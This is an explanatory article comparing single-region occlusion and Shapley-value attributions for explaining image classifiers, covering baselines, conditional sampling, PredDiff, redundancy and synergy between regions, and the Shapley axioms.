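# Pixel ablation and Shapley values as explanations of image classifiers

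## How hiding parts of an image is used to explain a classifier

An image classifier is a computer model, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "doberman" or "flatworm". The class with the highest score is the model's prediction. Researchers call the raw scores logits, and a further step converts them into probabilities that sum to one. Neither the logits nor the probabilities show which parts of the picture produced a high score. An attribution is an attempt to show this by assigning each part a number that measures its share in, or effect on, the score for one class.

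Many attribution methods work by hiding parts of the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which removes a candidate cause to see whether the effect disappears too. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on the human can hide the owner and check whether the prediction changes, or can hide the dog's snout to see how much it matters. Such suspicions are often justified. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) describes a well-known classifier that separated wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background.

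The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* walks through the simplest procedure. Cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid, paint one square black, run the classifier again and note the change. In the article's example the confidence fell furthest, from 95% to 67%, when the top-centre square was black, so that square gets the largest attribution. This is single-region occlusion, also known as ablation or leave-one-out. Shapley-value methods, which borrow a formula from game theory, hide many regions at once in many different combinations and average what each region adds. (Gradient methods, a separate family, hide nothing and instead compute how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in every pixel.)

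Neither approach has displaced the other. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which deals with classifiers for extremely large images, still compares occlusion with KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. Attribution methods in general don't agree very well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things, which is easier to see in a shared notation.

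### Regions, baselines and the value of a coalition

A region is the unit that a method hides or shows. It may be a single pixel, a square patch, or a superpixel, which is a connected group of similar pixels. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) adds object proposals and semantic masks, which are areas that another program has marked as probable objects. By default, according to Captum's *Feature Ablation* documentation, every input value is its own region. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and hiding one of them usually barely changes the classifier's output. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, give image data as the standard case where single features mean little and practitioners ask about groups. Captum users can instead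 supply a map of which pixels belong together. The software then hides each group as a block and gives every pixel in it the same number.

Hiding part of an image is harder than hiding a word from a text model, which will usually accept a sentence with a word missing. A convolutional network, the design behind many image classifiers, slides small filters across a complete rectangle of pixels. As Jain and colleagues point out, the network can't skip missing pixels. The hidden pixels must therefore be replaced with a baseline, which can be black, grey, random noise, a blurred copy of the region, or new content from a generative model.

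Vision transformers are an exception because they don't need a baseline. They cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a vector that also encodes the patch's position. Jain and colleagues drop the tokens of the hidden patches, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions. In every other design, the baseline is part of the model's input and the model may react to it, a distortion known as missingness bias.

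The set of regions left visible is a coalition, written S, and N stands for the set of all regions. Let x_S be the masked image that keeps the regions in S and has the baseline everywhere else. The value function is then

v(S) = the classifier's score for the chosen class on the image x_S.

v(N) is the score of the intact image, and v(∅) is the score when the baseline replaces every region. The marginal contribution of region i to a coalition S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in score when region i is added to S.

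Nagarajan and colleagues, who use the logit as the score, specify that the class stays fixed even if the masked image would get another label. They also note that the same region can raise the score for one class while lowering it for another. In their experiment, all the dog images and some of the cat images carry a red marker, so the marker becomes a cue for "dog" and may lower the score for "cat". Because an attribution is always for a particular class, a heat map is incomplete without the class name.

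Covert and colleagues set two conditions for properly removing parts of an image. When all regions are visible, the output must equal the original model's output, and when some regions are hidden, their original content must not influence the output. Filling the hidden regions with black or grey meets both conditions. Blurring them fails the second, because a large object such as a mountain remains visible and still affects the score.

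### Three choices behind each method

Covert and colleagues reviewed 26 existing methods and found that three choices specify nearly all of them: how the method removes features, which model output it studies, and how it summarizes the results for a person to read. The choices are independent, so any way of removing features can go with any output and any summary. In their experiments, they built more than 60 new methods by combining these choices in new ways.

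Instead of using a fixed colour, a method can also fill the removed region many times with values drawn from data and average the resulting scores. Marginal sampling draws these values without regard to the visible part of the image, while conditional sampling draws only values that plausibly go with it. Conditional sampling avoids strange composites, but it requires a good estimate of what could have been behind the mask, which is difficult for images.

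The second choice, the output, is most often the score of one class. Some methods instead use the model's loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true label. When an image is misclassified, a region that supports the wrong label gets a positive number if the output is that label's score, and a negative number if the output is the negated loss.

For the summary, occlusion takes a single difference per region,

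v(N) − v(N without i),

which is the region's marginal contribution to everything else. The Shapley value averages the region's marginal contributions over all orders in which the regions could appear. Other summaries exist, as this selection from the inventory of Covert and colleagues shows.

| Method | What replaces hidden pixels | Output | Summary for each region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | Class score | Score lost when only this region is hidden |
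| PredDiff | Conditional draws | Class score | Score lost when only this region is hidden |
| CXPlain | Zeros | Loss | Change when only this region is hidden |
| RISE | Zeros | Class score | Mean score of the masked images that show it |
| LIME for images | A default colour | Class score | Its coefficient in a fitted additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal draws | Class score | Shapley value |
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal draws | Class score | Shapley value |

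The published versions of occlusion and KernelSHAP differ both in how they fill hidden pixels and in how they summarize the results. A difference between their heat maps may come entirely from the filling, which makes it hard to tell whether averaging over coalitions is worthwhile. PredDiff and the conditional version of SHAP allow a better test of this because they remove pixels in the same way, explain the same output, and differ only in how they summarize the results.

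Occlusion itself can be matched in the same way. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* uses a baseline and a map of regions, as the library's ablation routine does, but it adds the regions to the baseline one by one in random order and averages the resulting changes. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) also describes both methods using masked inputs and a class logit. When the first two choices are the same, the two methods use different entries from the same list of v(S) values.

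Occlusion and Shapley values can differ substantially even for a simple model. Sarpong and Commey use one that multiplies two inputs, each equal to 1, with 0 as the baseline. In image terms, the score is 1 if both regions are visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either region reduces the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion assigns 1 to each. In the Shapley calculation, a region adds 0 if it appears first and 1 if it appears second, so each region receives the average, one half. Both answers are correct. Occlusion measures the loss from hiding each region separately, so its values need not sum to any particular total, while Shapley values divide the total score of 1 between the regions.

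If the baseline for the first region is changed from 0 to 1, the filling has the same effect as the original content. Hiding that region then changes nothing in any context, and both methods assign 0 to the first region and 1 to the second. The choice of filling can therefore matter as much as the choice of summary. Sarpong and Commey conclude from cases like this that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report their assumptions.

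### How position reaches the result

Occlusion and Shapley methods both leave the visible pixels in their original positions. If a dog's ear is in the upper left of the photograph, it is in the upper left of every masked image that shows it. Each masked image therefore preserves the arrangement of the visible pixels, and v(S) depends on that arrangement to the extent that the classifier does.

Many classifiers depend heavily on how the parts of an image are arranged. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cut each of 800 photographs into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the patches, which changes each patch's position but not its content. A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 28% of its original accuracy with standard training and 62% with a more modern training recipe. A vision transformer kept 64%, and human participants,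 who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, kept 76%. With a coarser 3 by 3 grid, even the standard ResNet-50 kept 83%, so it relies mostly on the arrangement within small neighbourhoods. The researchers acknowledge that some of the loss may come from the artificial edges between shuffled patches, though these edges alone seem unlikely to explain a drop this large.

Location within the frame can matter too. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that common convolutional networks encode a surprising amount of information about absolute position. This information comes from the border of zeros that these networks add around the image during processing, and networks without such padding did not encode position.

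In the summary step, however, neither the occlusion formula nor the Shapley formula takes into account which parts of the image are adjacent. Suppose someone numbers the nine squares of a 3 by 3 grid, runs the classifier on all 512 coalitions, and gives the list of scores to a colleague who has never seen the picture. The colleague can compute every occlusion result from ten of the scores and every Shapley value from the full list, without knowing which squares touch. Swapping the numbers of two squares throughout the list just swaps their attributions.

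*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) illustrates this with three pixels, two of which belong to the same phone. The Shapley formula treats all three alike. Spatial structure still affects Shapley values, because it affects each v(S), but the formula does not favor coalitions that show the whole phone over ones that show scattered bits of it. Occlusion doesn't either, though the issue hardly arises there because each test hides just one region of the full picture.

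Information about which parts of an image belong together has to come from elsewhere. The image can be divided beforehand into regions that follow the outlines of objects, or the grouping can be an extra input to the calculation that summarizes the results. Zhou and colleagues do the second with the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value that scores a part of the image while showing or hiding each of the other groups as a whole.

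### What the positions disagree about

Defenders of occlusion, of Shapley values and of connected regions all accept the set-up so far. They part over four questions:

- Which surroundings should count? Occlusion judges a region with everything else in view, and the Shapley value averages over surroundings from empty to complete. Fumagalli and colleagues treat these as two settings on one scale, with a third at the far end: the effect of a region alone against the baseline. The answers can differ even in sign. A region may help when little else is visible and hurt in the full picture.
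- Which unit should receive the number? Small regions give a finer map, but each then has less effect of its own. Larger ones that follow objects are easier to read, at the price of trusting whatever program drew the boundaries.
- What should replace the hidden pixels? Occlusion needs an answer only for one gap at a time. Shapley methods also need scores for images that are mostly filling, where an unsuitable baseline has more room to do damage.
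- How many evaluations of the classifier is the answer worth? Each run on one image is a forward pass. For 100 regions, occlusion takes one pass per region plus one for the intact image. An exact Shapley calculation takes 2 to the power of 100, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, so in practice Shapley values for images are nearly always estimates from a sample of coalitions.

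## The case for hiding one region at a time

Single-region occlusion gives region i the attribution

v(N) − v(N ∖ {i}),

where N ∖ {i} stands for all regions except i. A positive number means that the region supported the class, and a negative one that it counted against the class. Both signs can occur in one photograph, as Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, show with a bird that the network GoogLeNet labels "cockatoo". The bird's facial features support the label and parts of its body count against it. The researchers think the network most likely treats the body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf".

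*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that such a difference equals the region's own effect plus every interaction in which the region takes part, each counted in full. An interaction is the part of the score that depends on several regions jointly. In the previous section's example of two multiplied inputs, the whole score was an interaction, and occlusion credited all of it to each input. Fumagalli and colleagues call such a difference the region's "full" effect, as opposed to the "partial" effect that a Shapley value measures.

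### From single differences to a map

A fixed grid may cut an eye in half, so many users instead slide a square patch across the image and test every position. They choose the width of the patch and the stride, which is the number of pixels the patch moves between tests. When the stride is smaller than the width, the patches overlap and each pixel belongs to several of them.

Zintgraf and colleagues combine the overlapping results into a map by averaging them. For each pixel, they keep a running sum of the results from every patch that contains it and a count of those patches, then divide the sum by the count. With a patch 10 pixels wide and a stride of 1, a pixel in the middle of the image gets the average of 100 results, while a pixel in the corner gets only one result.

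Each pixel's score is therefore the average effect of hiding the patches that contain it, so an unimportant pixel beside an important eye gets part of its score from the eye. Zintgraf and colleagues expected that hiding a single pixel would do nothing, but it measurably changed the prediction. At that size, however, they found it hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. Very large patches gave blurry maps, so they chose a width of 10 pixels as a compromise.

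### The grey square

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network located the object in a photograph or only used the surroundings. They had trained the eight-layer network on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. They moved a grey square over a photograph and recorded, for each position, the probability of the correct class and the network's top-ranked label.

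In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the class score depended most on the wheel. In a third picture, which contained several objects, the strongest feature responded to faces, but the score depended on the dog.

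Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects. Three photographs can't establish that for a whole network, and some classifiers do rely on the background, as the wolves and huskies in the previous section showed. The car and the group picture are better evidence for the value of covering parts of an image. In both, someone looking only at the network's most active feature would have picked the wrong part, and covering regions corrected the mistake.

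The same two researchers also used occlusion to compare five frontal pictures of dogs. They covered the same facial part in each and measured how consistently the network's internal values changed across the pictures, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, the score was about 0.07 for either eye and about 0.08 for the nose, compared with 0.11 for randomly placed patches. Covering the left eye therefore changed the network's representation of each dog in a similar way, although no one had trained the network to identify eyes. By the seventh layer, the difference between facial parts and random patches had nearly vanished.

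However, the classifier can also respond to the grey square itself. Bolei Zhou and colleagues soon replaced the square with a patch of random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), but random pixels are no more natural than grey ones. A more principled solution came from work on other kinds of data.

### Filling the gap with likely content

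In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed prediction difference analysis, which asks what the classifier would predict if it did not know the value of one feature. They considered three ways to find out. One can mark the value as unknown, which few classifiers allow. One can retrain the classifier without the feature, which is hopeless for images with many thousands of pixels. Or one can try out the values that the feature might have had and average the predictions, giving likely values more weight:

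p(c | x without i) = Σ p(xᵢ | the rest of x) · p(c | the rest of x, xᵢ).

Here c is the class and the sum runs over all possible values of xᵢ. Because the probability of a value given everything else is hard to estimate, they replaced it with the overall frequency of that value in the data. This is a crude substitute for images, because a pixel in the middle of white feathers would be given colours from any photograph in the data.

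Zintgraf and colleagues adapted the method to images by hiding whole patches and filling them by conditional sampling. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose an inner patch to hide, 10 by 10 pixels in most of their experiments, and an outer patch of 14 by 14 around it.
2. Draw new content for the inner patch, given the visible pixels in the ring between the two squares. The model for this is a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve extended to many related quantities.
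3. Run the classifier on the altered image. Repeat with fresh draws, ten in all, and average the ten probabilities. More draws made no significant difference.
4. Compare this average with the prediction for the intact image, using log₂ odds(intact) − log₂ odds(hidden), where the odds are p/(1 − p).
5. Credit the result to every pixel in the inner patch, move on to the next position, and average the overlaps at the end.

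Log odds make changes near certainty easier to see. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 counts as 3.5 units and a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 as 3.2, although the second fall is more than four times as large in probability.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared this sampler with marginal sampling, which here meant copying patches from other photographs. On pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, the maps from the new sampler concentrated more on the object, while marginal sampling gave high values to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They judged these maps by eye, on images they had chosen from a small set, though they also printed results for 34 random ones. Each map took 20 to 70 minutes to compute, depending on the network.

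Another drawback is that a patch now gets a large number only if it both matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. If a small piece of an elephant's flank is hidden, the sampler will fill in something very like elephant skin. The prediction will hardly change, so the flank will get a low number even if the classifier relies heavily on skin texture.

### Two assumptions about images

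Zintgraf and colleagues state that their sampler assumes that a pixel depends most strongly on a small neighbourhood around it, and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. These assumptions make the calculation feasible, because one model of small patches can then be used at every position in every photograph.

Dependence on close neighbours describes fur, grass or sky well, but it is less accurate for objects with a known layout. With the usual settings the ring is two pixels wide, so the sampler must fill in 100 hidden pixels from 96 visible ones. If the patch covers a dog's left eye, the ring shows only fur, and the sampler will tend to produce more fur. A person who could see the rest of the face would expect an eye there, because the right eye is in view. The formula requires the probability of the hidden pixels given everything else in the picture, and by that standard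 the sampler overstates the left eye's importance. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that a sampler with more information about the whole image would do better.

The assumption that position makes no difference is doubtful for the photographs that most image classifiers learn from. People tend to put their subject in the middle, and the usual preparation of training photographs strengthens this tendency. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, cropped every training photograph to its central square. A ring of plain blue near the top edge probably surrounds more sky, while the same ring in the centre is more likely to surround a bird or a kite. A sampler that ignores position must draw from the same distribution in both places. The normal distribution adds another problem, because the spread of its draws does not depend on the ring's pixel values, so the draws vary as much inside a clear sky as inside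 a hedge.

How much this matters for photographs is uncertain, since Zintgraf and colleagues did not try a sampler that uses both the neighbours and the position. Their cruder sampler took its patches from the same place in other photographs, so it accounted for position but not neighbours, and it produced the worse maps. This suggests that neighbours matter more than position, at least at this patch size.

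Software often aligns medical scans so that a given coordinate is the same part of the body in every patient, and for these scans it is wrong to assume that position doesn't matter. Zintgraf and colleagues tested a correction on brain scans of 100 people with HIV and 70 healthy people, all fitted to a standard space. They divided the volume into a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 cells and let the sampler use the cell as well as the neighbouring values, which made the maps only slightly easier to interpret. The classifier was right only 69.3% of the time, and the researchers claim no medical validity for the maps.

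### PredDiff

*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) generalized the method to accept any set of pixels as a region and any sampler as the source of replacements, from random training images to a generative model. Ordinary occlusion is the version with a single draw from the sampler. With many draws, the user can also estimate the error of each attribution by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the average from random reselections of the draws.

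PredDiff compares log probabilities, whereas Zintgraf and colleagues compared log odds. Blücher and colleagues argue for log probabilities on the grounds that a measure of interaction between two regions should be zero if the regions provide independent evidence for a class. Differences of log probabilities can meet this requirement, provided that the sampler fills the two regions independently, but differences of log odds or of plain probabilities do not. The choice does not affect how separate regions of one image rank, because every comparison starts from the same prediction for the intact image, but it does change how far apart their values are.

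The main addition is a number for pairs. In the notation used here, the joint effect of regions i and j is

v(N ∖ {i}) + v(N ∖ {j}) − v(N) − v(N ∖ {i, j}).

The joint effect of two regions is the loss from hiding both, minus the two losses from hiding each alone. In a supporting pair, a positive joint effect means each region can compensate when the other is hidden. A negative joint effect means each region contributes more when the other is visible, so the separate losses count their shared effect twice.

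Blücher and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, dividing each image into about 50 superpixels. In an image of a 5, the empty space that distinguishes it from other digits had a strong joint effect with the corner of the stroke enclosing that space. In five photographs of birds, the strongest joint effects were between superpixels that were important individually, and randomly chosen superpixels had little joint effect.

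The researchers also ran PredDiff and a Shapley estimate on the digits with the same sampler, so that the methods differed only in how they summarized the results. The two kinds of map broadly agreed. Where they disagreed, PredDiff's joint effects usually accounted for at least part of the difference. For small pictures of digits, averaging over many coalitions therefore added little to what the researchers could learn by hiding one or two regions. This may not hold for crowded photographs.

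### Why its advocates prefer it

Hiding one region at a time is appealing partly because a reader can understand the result without any theory. It shows how the classifier's score for one photograph changes when that part is missing. *SAP-ViT* (2026), which introduces a classifier for medical images, describes altering the input as a direct way to examine a model's response to selected regions, but warns that the result depends on the masking. In *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, Valois, Niinuma and Fukui add that such methods assume very little about the model and can therefore explain almost any kind. Each region's result is also independent of the others, so a doctor who cares about one spot on a scan can test only that spot, whereas computing a Shapley value for it involves hiding many other regions too.

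A stronger argument is that hiding one region at a time leaves most of the image real. Blücher and colleagues call their approach the "least invasive" because it replaces only the region in question. If the picture has 100 equal patches, 99 of them remain real in every test. Shapley methods have to test some images that are mostly filled in, and the same researchers found it very hard to build samplers that fill such large gaps convincingly. A classifier's response to an image unlike anything in its training may reveal little about how it handled the original.

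Hiding even one region can cause missingness bias. Valois and colleagues point out that the score may drop because a blacked-out patch is unusual, rather than because the content it covers is missing. Conditional sampling and hiding fewer regions both reduce this problem, but neither removes it.

Finally, plain occlusion produces the same map each time it is run with the same model, patch, stride and baseline, because it involves no random choice of coalitions. (Prediction difference analysis does sample at random, but only to fill the hidden region.) Reproducing a map later also depends on good records. *Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?* (2026), a study of cross-sectional eye scans, began with leave-one-out maps from glaucoma classifiers. To avoid having to fill the hidden patch, its researchers dropped that patch's encoded values from an average and recomputed the average from the other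 patches. But the old patch-level maps proved sensitive to numerical precision and colour scaling. The researchers now present them as archived pictures without numerical results, since a reproducible analysis would require recovering the original arrays, the exact model versions and the plotting settings.

### When the evidence has a backup

The main objection is that two regions can both receive zero even when the prediction depends entirely on the pair. If either region is enough for the prediction, hiding one changes nothing because the other remains. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) call the removal of one feature at a time "myopic" in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. The objection is almost as old as prediction difference analysis, which Kononenko helped invent.

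This happens with real photographs. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, removed a zebra's head from a picture of two zebras and tested five networks on the edited picture. The probability of "zebra" stayed at 0.9999 in AlexNet and Inception-v3, fell from 0.9999 to 0.9995 in VGG16, and rose slightly in ResNet. The largest fall was in DenseNet, from 0.9805 to 0.9711. Removing parts of the body had equally little effect, presumably because plenty of stripes remained. The upper limit of 1 on probabilities doesn't fully explain these small changes, because the problem persisted in some of the networks when Gu and Tresp used the raw scores.

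Defenders can reply that zero is the right answer, because these networks did not need the head when the rest of the picture was in place. A zebra standing with its head behind a tree would probably have received the same label. The mistake is to conclude that the networks did not use the head. Blücher and colleagues make a similar reply to the example of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The separate attributions are zero, but the joint effect of the pair is not, so an analysis that includes the joint effect detects the backup. They also see an advantage in the zeros. When two features always occur together, Shapley values divide the credit evenly between them, while PredDiff's values tend to zero. Blücher and colleagues take this as a sign that a nonzero PredDiff value reflects the model and not a correlation in the data.

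The reply works for each value but less well for the map as a whole. Gu and Tresp show a photograph of a tiger in which prediction difference analysis marks the grass as relevant. Their explanation is that hiding part of the tiger barely lowers the classifier's score, since the other parts remain, so even a small drop from hiding some grass makes the grass stand out. A viewer who wants to know what the classifier recognised will be misled, even if every value is correct.

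Joint effects only partly solve the problem. Blücher and colleagues usually look for them by starting from the region with the highest individual value, which may be a patch of grass if the picture has many redundant regions. Testing pairs may also not be enough. If a zebra's stripes appear in ten places and any one of them is enough for the classifier to recognize the animal, hiding two leaves eight, so the joint effect of every pair is also zero. Hiding the whole animal at once would reveal its importance, but someone would first have to decide which pixels belong to it.

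## The case for averaging over combinations of regions

In the zebra example, any one of ten striped regions is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, so a region's effect shows only in images where the other nine are hidden. The Shapley value averages over every combination of regions, so nobody has to guess which regions can replace each other. When the ten regions are revealed in a random order, the first raises the score by 1 and the other nine add nothing. Each region is equally likely to come first, so each receives an attribution of 0.1, and the ten attributions add up to 1.

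### Two ways to write the same average

Let n be the number of regions and φᵢ the Shapley value of region i. The zebra calculation used the version based on orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)].

The sum runs over all n! orders π in which the regions could appear, and P is the set of regions that appear before region i in π.

Many orders share the same P, so it is possible to group them. If a coalition S comes before region i, its members can appear in |S|! different sequences, where |S| is the number of regions in S. The n − |S| − 1 regions that come after i can appear in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Grouping the orders gives a weighted sum over coalitions:

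φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all coalitions that do not contain i.

With three regions, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other region, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. With n regions, the coalitions of each size share a total weight of 1/n. In a picture with 100 regions, the single-region occlusion result therefore has a weight of 1/100 in the Shapley value, and so does the region's effect when it appears alone against the baseline. The remaining 98/100 is spread over the region's effects when some of the other regions are visible and some are not.

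### Gloves and wages

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players can form coalitions and share what they earn. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's value as their expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In one of its examples, some players own a left glove and others a right glove. A pair is worth $1, and an unpaired glove is worth nothing.

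With one left glove and two right gloves, the left glove completes a pair unless it comes first in the order, so its owner's value is 2/3 of a dollar. The owners of the right gloves get 1/6 each. Single-region occlusion would assign the full dollar to the left glove and nothing to either right glove, because removing one right glove still leaves a pair. In a picture, the left glove could correspond to a zebra's head and the right gloves to two patches of stripes, if the classifier needs the head and at least one patch.

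Shapley knew this alternative from economics. He writes that under pure competition, the price of the glove in oversupply would be zero. In another example, about a landlord and farm labourers, the competitive wage is what one labourer adds when everyone else is already working, which is the occlusion formula. Shapley presents his value as a "fair division" that gives players on the oversupplied side some credit. The same reasoning appeals to people who want to explain classifiers. The stripes helped to produce the label, so an attribution of zero seems wrong.

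### Four axioms

The value also has a mathematical justification. Four conditions, known as axioms, determine it completely:

- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the intact image minus the score when the baseline covers everything. Game theorists set v(∅) to zero, but a classifier usually gives even a blank picture some score, so it has to be subtracted.
- **Symmetry.** If two regions add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same attribution. Looking alike is not enough. A dog's two eyes qualify only if the score responds to them identically in every masked image.
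- **Dummy.** A region that never changes the score, whatever else is visible, gets zero. With a black baseline, a patch that is already completely black is a dummy.
- **Linearity.** If one score is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Someone who averages the logits of two networks can therefore average their maps, provided that both use the same regions and baseline. Similarly, the map for the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit is the difference between the two maps.

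Only the Shapley value satisfies all four for every possible value function. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. It begins with simple games in which the score is 1 if every region in some set T is visible, and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to every region outside T. By symmetry the regions inside T must receive equal amounts, and by efficiency these must add up to 1, so each gets 1/|T|. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, one for each non-empty set T, and linearity then fixes its attributions too. (The article on the *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists three axioms instead of four, because its version of efficiency also covers dummies.)

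Occlusion satisfies all of these axioms except efficiency. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that it meets the dummy axiom and anonymity, which means that relabelling the regions only relabels the results. Symmetry follows from anonymity. Occlusion is also linear, because it is a difference between two scores. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the Shapley value only for someone who wants to divide up a total. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see efficiency as part of the question, since the aim is to distribute the whole difference between two predictions. But a developer who asks what would happen if the dog's owner were missing from the photograph is asking a different question, and doesn't need the values to add up to a total.

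### From game theory to classifiers

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to explaining single predictions in 2010. They note that Keinan and colleagues had used it in 2004 to locate functions in biological and artificial networks. They object to hiding one feature at a time, using the expression "1 OR 1" as an example. Masking either value alone leaves the result at 1, so both values look irrelevant.

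Their solution compares each prediction with the answer expected when both values are unknown. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the expected answer is 3/4, because only "0 OR 0" gives 0. Learning that either value is 1 raises the expected answer to 1, and learning the other value adds nothing. The total gain of 1/4 is split equally, so each value receives 1/8.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko did not begin with Shapley's axioms. They assumed that the change in prediction for any set of known features is a sum of contributions, one for every subset. In the notation used here,

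v(S) − v(∅) = Σ_W I(W),

where W runs over all non-empty subsets of S. If W contains one region, I(W) is that region's effect when it is the only one visible. If W contains several, I(W) is whatever they produce jointly that none of the smaller subsets accounts for. They then divided each joint contribution equally among its members, on the grounds that it would not exist without every one of them:

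φᵢ = Σ_W I(W) / |W|,

where W now runs over all sets that contain i. They proved that this is the Shapley value. An earlier version of their method had retrained the classifier for each subset of features. The 2010 version keeps the classifier as it is and averages its predictions over possible values of the unknown features.

The approach became widely known through SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They considered explanations that approximate the model by adding up a constant and one number for each visible feature, and they imposed three conditions. Local accuracy requires the sum to equal the model's output for the original input. Missingness requires any feature absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a feature's marginal contribution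 to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution in the first model is at least as large too. Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy all three conditions.

Lundberg and Lee conclude that any other additive method violates local accuracy or consistency. Occlusion violates local accuracy. It is consistent, because if a region's marginal contribution is at least as large in one model as in another for every coalition, it is also at least as large in the nearly complete picture. Whether their theorem counts against occlusion therefore depends on the same disputed question of whether the numbers should add up. The same paper introduced KernelSHAP.

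The proofs also take the value function as given. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that researchers have filled in missing features in many ways and obtained very different Shapley values, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". In one of their examples, a model takes inputs x and y and returns y². In the data, x = 5 occurs only with y = 5, and this combination is very rare. The prediction for it is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. With conditional sampling, knowing that x = 5 determines the prediction just as knowing that y = 5 does, so each input gets half of the difference, or 11.25, although the model never uses x.

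They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten inputs. Conditional sampling gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. An equivalent for images would be a classifier that uses only a dog's head. If the filling depends on what is visible, revealing the tail makes the filled-in head more like a dog's, and the tail gets some of the credit. The tail does change v(S), so no axiom has failed. But whether a region is a "dummy" now depends on both the classifier and the filling, so a nonzero attribution doesn't prove that the network used the tail.

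### Two games with the same answer

Even with an agreed value function, averaging loses information. Suppose a picture has only two regions, A and B, and scores zero when neither is visible. If the regions are redundant, either alone might give a score of 0.8 and both together 0.9. If they are synergistic, neither has any effect alone, but both together might also give 0.9. Each region's Shapley value is 0.45 in both cases, so the values don't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

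When regions A and B are redundant, hiding A reduces the score from 0.9 to 0.8, so occlusion assigns 0.1 to A, and likewise to B. In the Shapley calculation, A adds 0.8 if it appears first and 0.1 if it appears second, for an average of 0.45. When the regions are synergistic, hiding either one reduces the score from 0.9 to 0. A adds nothing if it appears first and 0.9 if it appears second, so its average is again 0.45. The third row of the table adds a game in which each region always contributes the same amount.

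| Game | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Occlusion, each region | Shapley value, each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Additive | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The occlusion results add up to 0.2 in the redundant game and 1.8 in the synergistic one, although the score is 0.9 in both. It would therefore be a mistake to report that a region "accounts for" some percentage of the score because hiding it lowers the score by that much. The Shapley values do add up to the score, but they are identical in all three games, so someone who sees 0.45 for each region can't tell whether the classifier has a backup or needs both regions. In the redundant and synergistic games, no test on any masked image produces a change of 0.45. A developer who expects covering region A to lower the score by 0.45 will see it fall by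 0.1 in the redundant game and 0.9 in the synergistic one.

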